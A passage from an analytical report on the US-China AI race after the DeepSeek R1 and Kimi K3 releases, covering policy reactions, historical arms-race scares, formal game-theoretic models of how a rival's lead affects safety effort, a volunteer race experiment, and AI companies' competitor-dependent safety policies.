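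On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, publicly agreed. Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it so because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) and ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

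Trump repeated the argument after a summit with Xi later that month. In *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he refused to slow down "because we're leading China by a lot", and gave the same reason for not cooperating. On 29 September he added that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026), Gold thought that Trump's position contrasted even with Xi's. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had not changed his position by 2 October.

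Trump's reasoning makes it hard to blame K3 for his policy. Sacks had used K3 to argue that China was close, so the United States must not slow down. Two months later, Trump gave the opposite reason for not slowing down, that China was far behind. If officials would race whether the lead was short or long, news about the lead would not change their policy.

The laboratories' calls to slow down need the same scrutiny as the politicians' talk of a race. BNN Bloomberg's *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) observed in September that both countries kept racing while voicing their concerns. On 29 September, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more independent and persistent. A company that asks everyone to slow down gives up little if it expects the government to refuse, and a leading company may gain from rules that make it harder for rivals to catch up.

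In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit.

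Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This is stronger evidence than the proposals, because Anthropic loses time whatever its rivals do. The delay is short and involves only one company, but it came four months after K3, when a company that saw its lead disappearing should have been least willing to wait.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

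On 29 September 2026, Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of the board in charge of the results.

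The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and Amodei called it "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Basu saw the accord as a response to a run of safety failures, so K3 probably didn't cause it.

The accord should not count as a step to slow the race either. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) examined the official text and found that it sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. A company that fully complies still gains as much from being first as it did before the accord.

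### Sputnik, the missile gap and the German bomb

It will take years to learn what companies and governments privately decided after R1 and K3, but historians already know how some earlier scares turned out.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Many Americans believed their country had fallen badly behind in rockets, and therefore in missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. They were partly right, because the Soviet rocket was more powerful than any American one. But the gap in satellites was small. In 1956, a US Army team had flown a rocket that it thought could have reached orbit with an extra stage, and the United States launched its own satellite in January 1958.

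The US government was already working on a satellite and long-range missiles before Sputnik, so the launch did not cause those programmes. But although the United States was only modestly behind the Soviet Union, the launch led to large changes within a year. In 1958 the United States created the space agency NASA and the military research agency now known as DARPA, and passed a law to fund more teaching of science and languages.

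The missile gap was almost entirely imaginary. In 1958, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Soviet leaders encouraged these fears by boasting about their missile production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. By 1961, the United States had about 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Photographs from the first spy satellites helped reveal the mistake.

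The United States kept building up its missile forces even after learning that it was not behind. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. In March, Kennedy still asked Congress for money to build missile submarines faster and to double the capacity for producing Minuteman missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. McNamara said in a 1967 speech that his country would not have needed so many weapons if it had known more about Soviet plans. In 1961 he had known that the Soviet Union had few missiles, but not how many it would build. Similarly, a government can fear a future gap in AI even when its present lead is large.

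The fear of a German atomic bomb also turned out to be mistaken. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt the next year that Germany might build a bomb. In 1942, the German army gave up trying to build one for the war. Allied investigators found evidence of this in late 1944, but the American project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was one of the few people who left it when they learned that there was no German bomb.

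Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, quote the remark as something he wrote to Roosevelt, but it comes from a 1947 *Newsweek* article, published two years after Roosevelt died. Einstein was describing only his own part, which was mainly signing letters that urged the government to act, so his remark doesn't show that the United States would not have built the bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues do think, though, that uncertainty about Germany was one reason development took priority over caution.

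In both mistaken cases, fear of a rival started or enlarged a programme, and the programme did not shrink when better information arrived. By then it had money, staff and other purposes. Two mistakes are not a fair sample of all races, but they suggest checking whether R1 had an effect that lasted after its lead over expectations had gone. The lag was back above nine months in January 2026, and no American company or agency is known to have relaxed in response.

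### Why R1 was not a Sputnik moment

Huw Roberts argued soon after R1's release that it had little in common with Sputnik. In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, he defined a Sputnik moment as one in which China surpasses American capabilities, which R1 did not do. Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques, could copy the rest from its publications, and had more computing power. Roberts also thought that the export controls had not yet had their full effect, and noted that DeepSeek's founder had called access to chips the company's biggest challenge.

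Roberts thought that China could still overtake the United States in two ways. It might put cheap models to better use across its economy, which Americans would notice only slowly. Or it might succeed with a different kind of AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, while American companies spent everything on larger models. He saw signs that larger models were bringing smaller gains, but that worry now looks weaker because the best models have improved quickly since then.

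His definition suits the question of who is ahead, but Sputnik is equally famous for how Americans responded. R1 also falls short of Sputnik by that measure. The American government created no agency like NASA in response to it, and Stargate, the one programme of comparable size, was already under way. K3 came closer to Sputnik in the alarm it caused in Washington, but by early December 2026 its main result was a tighter version of existing controls.

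### Which changes the releases caused

The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen at a steady rate since September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1. If R1, released four months later, had made American companies develop AI much faster, the best models should have started improving faster in early 2025. The new method of training reasoning models explains the steady pace more simply than R1 does. But a single rate for the whole period could hide a small acceleration after R1, and companies could have worked harder just to keep up the same rate.

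The table gives a judgment on each change, based on its date, other likely causes, and whether it went in the direction expected from fear of a rival.

| Change | Effect of the release | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published open-weight models and showed more of its models' reasoning | R1 was probably a main cause | Fairly high |
| Baidu made its chatbot free and decided to publish weights | R1 was probably the main cause | High |
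| OpenAI brought releases forward | R1 may have moved some dates by weeks; o3-mini was on schedule | Low |
| American companies spent more on data centres | R1 did not cause the plans announced before 27 January, including Stargate, and probably had little effect on later ones | High for the early plans, moderate for the rest |
| Washington adopted a policy of winning the race | R1 did not start it, but probably strengthened the support for open models | High for the start, moderate for the rest |
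| Washington allowed more Nvidia sales to China | R1 was at most a minor cause | Moderate |
| Beijing and Alibaba invested more in AI | R1 probably reinforced existing plans | Moderate |
| US officials accused Moonshot and considered banning Chinese models | K3 was the direct cause | High |
| Washington restricted Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres | K3 probably added urgency to an existing effort | Low to moderate |
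| American laboratories sped up after K3 | No clear sign; their leaders called for a slowdown, and Anthropic delayed a training run | Low, because internal schedules are secret |

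## How the size of the lead affects safety in formal models of a race

A company can keep to its release schedule after a rival's surprise and still do less safety work. Outsiders can see launch dates and budgets, but they can seldom see how carefully a company tested an AI model or which tests it skipped. Game theorists instead calculate how careful a developer would be if it weighed the gain from winning against the danger of rushing. In the simplest formal model, a shorter lead always makes the leader less careful, but later models reverse that result for some kinds of race.

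### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

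A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high because the rivals are hostile or because the winner would gain great power over the loser.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team leads the next by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without tempting the second team to overtake. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by choosing a little less than *s* − Δ. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

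$$s - \Delta \le (1-e)s, \quad \text{which means} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity between teams, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. The risk of disaster is 1 minus the safety level. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a 40% risk, and a lead of 0.3 gives a 70% risk. With enmity at 0.5, the same fall in the lead raises the risk from zero to 40%, so halving the enmity exactly offsets halving the lead. The relevant enmity is the second team's, because that team decides whether to overtake.

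The formula measures the lead, Δ, relative to the speed a team could gain by dropping every precaution, rather than in months. If dropping them all would save ten months, a Δ of 0.6 is a six-month lead and a Δ of 0.3 is a three-month lead.

### What the teams know about each other

Rivals also learn from a release like R1 how capable a competitor is. To study the effect of such knowledge, Armstrong and colleagues let each team's capability fall anywhere between 0 and μ with equal probability. When μ is high, skill matters much more than corner-cutting. They then calculated the risk before anyone knows the teams' capabilities.

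If teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level *s*. A team that gives up a small amount of safety ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*).

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses safety *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams skip precautions that strong teams do not need to skip. The best of *n* teams has an average capability of *n*μ/(*n* + 1), which gives the first formula in the table's second row. If all capabilities are public, the leader follows the Δ/*e* rule, and the average lead is μ/(*n* + 1).

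| What each team knows | Risk of disaster when μ is low | Risk when μ is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1-\frac{\mu}{en}$ if $\mu < en$ | 0 |
| Its own capability | $1-\frac{n\mu}{(n+1)(en-e+1)}$ if $\mu < en-e+1$ | $\frac{(en-e+1)^n}{(n+1)\mu^n}$ |
| Everyone's capability | $1-\frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}$ if $\mu < e$ | $1-\frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}+\frac{(\mu-e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^n}$ |

The next table applies these formulas to six cases.

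| Teams | Enmity | μ | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if they know their own capability | Risk if they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Public knowledge is usually the most dangerous, especially when skill matters a lot. The exception is the fourth row, where enmity is low and corner-cutting matters more than skill. When teams know only their own capability, a dangerous winner has to be a weak team, so all the others must be weak too. When capabilities are public, a dangerous race requires only that a second team be close behind the leader, which is much more likely.

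Adding teams usually raises the risk. But when knowledge is private, enmity is low and μ is high, adding teams can lower the risk slightly, as the last two rows show, because it is less likely that all of the teams are weak.

Individual races vary widely around these averages. In a race between two bitter rivals (*e* = 1), a leader with a capability of 1.6 that does not know its rival's capability chooses safety 0.8, a 20% risk. If it then learns that its rival is at 1.3, the lead is only 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. If it learns that the rival is at 0.4, it chooses complete safety. Averaged over every capability a weaker rival could have, the risk is 31%. The 20% and 31% figures assume different rules about what the teams can see, and the teams act on what they learn, so the rise does not violate conservation of expected evidence.

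### Luck and decisiveness

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its advantage is tiny. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. With two states whose scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{\exp(m k_1)}{\exp(m k_1) + \exp(m k_2)}$$

where *m* is *decisiveness*, how surely a small advantage in performance wins the race. A score advantage of 0.3 wins 57% of the time when *m* is 1, 82% when it is 5 and 95% when it is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model.

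Luck matters most when rivals are close. Under the Δ/*e* rule, a tie means no safety and certain disaster. In the model with luck, a tied state that gives up a small amount of safety ε raises its chance of winning by only *m*ε/4. That is worth *mεes*/4 to it, and the cost is ε/2, because it wins half the time. The two balance at

$$s = \frac{2}{me}$$

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. With enmity at 0.9, tied rivals run a 78% risk of disaster when *m* is 10, a 56% risk when it is 5, and no risk when it is 2. A revealed tie is therefore alarming only if a small advantage is likely to settle the race.

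News about a rival's capability can therefore reduce competition if it shows that the states are far apart, or lead them to cut back sharply on safety if it shows that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the harm outweighs the benefit only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness, *m*, passes about 6. At that level, a state with a score advantage of 0.3 wins 86% of the time.

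As luck grows more important, rivals that know they are close in capability quickly become more careful, because each gains much less by cutting corners. A weak state that does not know its rival's capability becomes careful more slowly, because it still suspects it is behind. The race remains at least as safe when states do not know even their own capability as when each knows only its own.

Decisiveness is hard to measure, but it probably rises as a technology matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and it spent far more on the work. The example fits the model, but fear of Germany and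 the American entry into the war also explain the increase in spending.

The paper's other examples also suggest that secrecy matters. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not start a race, partly because they did not know how far it had got. But secrecy can also be dangerous because it can make a weaker rival look stronger, as it did in the missile gap.

### When catching up makes a race safer

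In the models discussed so far, each side chooses its level of safety once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies a race that unfolds over time. Two states learn about a dangerous technology in steps, from level 1 to level 3. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely.

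A state that expects to win later has more reason to wait than a laggard does. Suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits, and its payoffs are 0 for winning, −0.9 for losing and −1 for a disaster. If it deploys now, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a 70% chance of achieving nothing and losing later. Its expected payoff from deploying is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.7 × (−0.9), or −0.73, which is better than the −0.9 from waiting. If its payoff for losing were only −0.3, deploying would have an expected payoff of −0.31, and it would prefer to wait.

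*Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that when rivals are very hostile and the laggard is capable enough to have a real chance of winning, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. In one example, a deployment at the limit of a state's knowledge causes a disaster 11% of the time, but one a level below that limit does so only 1% of the time. Once the laggard has caught up, it can achieve what it was gambling on at a 1% risk of disaster instead of 11%. It can also hope to win later with a safer version.

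When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to win even by taking safety risks, the laggard waits. In these cases, catching up gives it a reason to compete, which raises the risk, as in the basic model. Between bitter rivals, the danger may therefore be greatest when the laggard is close enough to win by taking safety risks but too far behind to win safely.

This complicates the argument for using export controls to create a lead. A large lead might persuade a hostile laggard to give up, but a small one might leave it desperate. Stafford and colleagues considered whether other countries could make the world safer by helping a laggard catch up or a leader pull away. They warned against generalising from the result and thought that reducing enmity might work better. Using a related model in *IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) found that when the rewards are high, rivals can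 avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. They proposed deals in which the leader shares technology. These deals can last because the laggard can still resume racing if the leader breaks its promise.

Safer technology can also make a race more dangerous, because states become more willing to use it. In one low-enmity example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, neither state deploys its most powerful versions when deploying one carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If research brings that risk below about 17%, both states deploy them at every stage and the overall risk rises. The overall risk falls again only with further safety improvements. At higher enmity, states are already using their most dangerous versions, so safety research is more likely to help.

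### Stopping, pausing and hidden progress

Danger can also restrain competitors. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that keep improving their technology until each decides to stop for good. The more advanced the leading technology becomes, the faster the risk of disaster grows. Stopping removes the future risk and lets a firm keep profiting from what it has already built. A firm therefore continues only while further progress raises its profits at a higher proportional rate than the rate at which disaster might strike.

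In one example, a firm's profits rise at a rate of 0.3 with its own progress alone, and at 0.8 if progress also lets it win business from an equally advanced rival. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 and grows. Without rivalry, the firms stop when it reaches 0.3, by which point the formulas imply a 22% cumulative chance of disaster. With rivalry, they stop at 0.8, after a cumulative chance of 78%. A leader two units of progress ahead has less business left to win, so its profits rise at only 0.42 and it would accept less danger. As in the basic model, a close rival makes the leader more willing to take risks.

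The firms stop if each sees immediately when the other has stopped. If detection is slow, a firm that stops first may fall far behind before its rival responds. Racing until disaster can then become an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is a type that never stops, and if trust is low enough, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop.

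In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms pause and resume. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the disaster rate from racing:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms do better by racing together than by holding back together, and a lasting joint slowdown from a tied start is impossible.
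- Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research ran at 90% of the firms' top speed, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes restraint easier.

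In this model, a laggard adds no danger by catching up, because the risk depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. A leader that is willing to hold back waits while the laggard races to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety research does. But if safety research is too far behind, the leader races on rather than waiting.

Hidden progress makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) during a detection delay of *L*. With the same values, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate of 0.9, under the formulas, this restraint can survive a delay of up to 0.61 units of time. At a disaster rate of 0.6, it can survive a delay of up to 0.09. If the disaster rate is above the upper limit of 1, it can survive any delay.

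This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge about rivals usually raises the risk, but the two results concern different kinds of knowledge. In the 2013 model, teams learn who is ahead just before making a single choice, and they have no agreement to protect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm needs to know whether the other is still holding back. R1 showed how capable DeepSeek was in January 2025 but revealed much less about how fast it was working in private. The release therefore provided more of the information that can alarm a leader than of the information that makes a mutual slowdown possible.

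### Uncertainty and the room for a pause

Governments may have to choose between racing and pausing, rather than choosing a level of safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that face this choice over superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of experts. A state that pauses avoids this risk but is less likely to win.

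The harm from losing control can exceed the benefit of winning, which the 2013 model ruled out by its choice of scale. The table uses the paper's formulas to show how large the harm must be, as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win, before a state prefers to pause. It assumes that the loser gains nothing.

| Position | Uncertainty | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
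| Level with its rival | Low (0.1) | 1.6 times | 8.9 times |
| Level with its rival | Moderate (0.2) | 0.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Ahead by 0.2 | Low (0.1) | At any cost | 1.4 times |
| Behind by 0.2 | Low (0.1) | 3.6 times | 16.4 times |

Suppose both states think that losing control would be three times as bad as winning would be good. If neither is ahead and uncertainty is low, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so. With moderate uncertainty, each pauses whatever the other does. If one is ahead and uncertainty is low, the leader pauses but the other races, hoping to overtake it.

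Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence can be built. In their formulas, it acts like luck in the race. An uncertainty of 0.1 has the same effect on who wins as a decisiveness of 10, and 0.2 has the same effect as a decisiveness of 5. The finding therefore supports Emery-Xu and colleagues' result that less decisive races are safer. It does not show that uncertainty about a rival's position helps, which Roussel and colleagues expect but left for future work.

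### Testing the assumptions

In most of these models, the race has a definite end. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one country will develop AI able to replace human thinking in most work. R1 did not end the race, since OpenAI soon moved ahead again with o3. A company that falls behind in one such round loses some customers, which corresponds to low enmity and gives it little reason to risk a disaster. The assumption of a single, final winner would fit better if one side's AI began to automate AI research and turned a small lead into a lasting one.

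The loser of the race may also cause a disaster, for example while testing its own system, so Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version of their model in which the loser's precautions also count. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so both become less careful. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, safety falls to 55% of its level in the original version, unless the cap of 1 on safety applies. This version suits open-weight AI models better than the original, because an AI model's weaknesses can do harm even if its developer never wins the race.

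Safety does not always slow a team as much as it does in the basic model. Suppose the first precautions slow a team only a little and the last ones slow it much more, so that safety *s* reduces its speed by *s*² instead of *s*. With enmity at 1, the leader's safety becomes the square root of Δ. A fall in the lead from 0.6 to 0.3 then still raises the risk, but by fewer percentage points (from 23% to 45%, instead of from 40% to 70%). Some safety work might also make a product more useful, in which case competition would encourage it.

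A developer with more resources can also use them to increase both speed and safety. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), extra resources always bring the technology sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on how many firms are competing. They can make the outcome safer when there are few competitors, but when there are many, firms may keep racing even if they expect the technology to do more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

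All these models assume that the players know how dangerous their choices are. Real developers disagree about this, and a developer that sees no danger behaves much like the type in *Racing to Ruin* that never stops. Developers may also be able to influence how fast knowledge about safety improves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists its fixed rate of learning about safety as a limitation and outlines an extension in which players can spend resources to learn faster.

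Treating the United States and China as single players hides the competition inside each country. In the basic model, a leader's safety depends on the rival most likely to overtake it, which may be another American company. If OpenAI was already choosing its precautions with Google in mind when R1 came out, a Chinese model slightly further behind than Google's might not have changed them.

A Chinese company's progress could still matter if the company was more hostile than the leader's nearest competitor. Extending the overtaking condition to rivals with different enmities limits the leader's safety to the smallest ratio of lead to enmity (Δ/*e*) among them. Suppose an American rival is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.3, which allows safety of 0.67. A Chinese rival 0.6 behind with an enmity of 1 allows only 0.6. If the Chinese rival closes to 0.3 behind, the leader's safety falls to 0.3, even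 though its nearest competitor has not moved.

### What a release like R1 changes in these models

R1 bears most directly on Δ, but only to the extent that it surprised the leader. The release also made DeepSeek's capability easier to see and may have added a serious competitor. In the basic model, with public capabilities, enmity at 1 and μ at 4, going from two teams to three raises the risk from 23% to 32%.

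R1's effect on decisiveness is harder to judge. Its published recipe made progress on reasoning models more predictable, which should make small differences in skill matter more. But the recipe also helps others catch up, so being first with a reasoning model is worth less.

R1 gave no direct evidence about enmity or about how likely advanced AI is to cause a disaster. But reactions to a release, such as the American accusations against Moonshot after Kimi K3, could change enmity. In the basic model, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 would halve the leader's safety at any fixed lead of 0.5 or less.

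The size of the effect also depends on how much time precautions take, which cannot be learned from a release. Based on the midpoints of the ranges in Epoch AI's index, R1 cut the Chinese lag from 5.6 months to 2.7. If dropping all precautions would save a developer ten months, these lags correspond to leads of 0.56 and 0.27. With enmity at 1, the risk in the basic model rises from 44% to 73%. If dropping them would save only one month, the leader could take every precaution and still be ahead both before and after R1, so the release would not change the risk.

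## Evidence on whether closer rivals do less safety work

Most race models predict that a leader takes less care when a bitter rival catches up, but direct evidence is scarce. Companies rarely publish how much time they spend on safety, and we can't observe what would have happened in 2025 without R1. The closest thing to a test is an online game that volunteers played for a few pounds. Companies' written rules and their behaviour in 2026 are harder to interpret, but they are evidence from the real race.

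### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play two companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

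The danger was a setback that wiped out everything a player had earned in the race, and only winning or tied players faced it. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time therefore faced a 30% risk.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players' general willingness to gamble to affect how often they chose it. Neither prediction held. After the first round, both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite order, but the summary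 statistics are clear.) That difference was barely significant, and it was not significant in the main regressions, which covered 2,888 choices by 338 people.

Players may have largely ignored the maximum risk because taking a small risk could win the whole prize. Against an opponent who chose Safe in all nine rounds, a player could win by choosing Unsafe once. Even in the 90% group, this carried only a 10% risk of a setback. Choosing Unsafe once earned about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for choosing Safe every round and tying.

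The paper's main findings come from unplanned analyses. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient was about 0.6, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would have a 65% chance after an Unsafe one. In a different model, which gave each pair its own baseline, the coefficient fell to 0.28 and was no longer significant at the 5% level. Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

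The evidence on falling behind is weaker. The table shows the effect of being one step further behind, calculated from the coefficients of the paper's fullest model.

| Player's last choice | Opponent's last choice | Odds of choosing Unsafe when one step further behind |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1.34 times as high |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.08 times as high |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.84 times as high |
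| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0.81 times as high |

Only the first row clearly fits the paper's title. That effect was barely significant in this model (p = 0.048) and not significant in a version that left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, less likely to repeat it when they were behind. In simpler models that estimated one effect for all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not significant.

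These results may understate the effect of falling behind. Players could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their opponent, so those in front tended to be the ones who liked Unsafe from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han did not give randomly chosen players a head start, which would have separated the effect of position from that of habit. They acknowledge that their results are only associations, although "drives" in the title suggests a cause. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one.

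### A private setback and a shared catastrophe

A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, but an AI catastrophe would also hurt the loser of the race and people who never took part. A developer that counts only its own losses would ignore most of that harm, so it might take more risks than the volunteers did.

The risk of a shared disaster also changes the incentives of the player who is behind. In the game, a rival's setback did that player no harm, so it had no reason to worry about how carefully the rival played. A company that might suffer from its rival's accident has a reason not to rush that rival. But its own caution protects it less, because the rival may cause the disaster anyway.

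The game's rules also encouraged risk by giving the whole prize to a player who led by just half a step. Over nine rounds, a player who always chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent would earn about 122 units if no setback came, and the opponent would earn about 5. Losing was therefore almost as bad as a setback, which corresponds to an enmity of about 0.96. But a company that falls behind for a few months usually keeps most of its customers and can try again, so the experiment is better evidence about a final, winner-take-all race than about the kind of race R1 was part of.

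The study's more robust result is about a rival's actions rather than its lead. A release like R1 shows both how capable a rival is and how well it has protected its model. If companies behave like the volunteers, a rival's visible carelessness may affect their own safety work more than its benchmark scores do.

### Rules that depend on competitors

Leading American companies have written a similar reaction into their safety policies, which set out the tests and safeguards they plan for dangerous models. Google DeepMind updated its policy in February 2025, shortly after R1 came out. In a passage quoted by Transformer, the company warned that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether" other developers adopted similar ones.

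OpenAI added a more specific clause to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April. OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

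OpenAI is not known to have announced any use of the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It said in August that it was rewriting the document, but on 1 September it applied the existing version to its new model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra was the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and so needed stronger safeguards.

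Anthropic made the largest change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that under its earlier policy the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

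The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates the company's own plans from a stricter list of measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic does promise to delay its work in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress.

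In one situation, Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the other, all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs.

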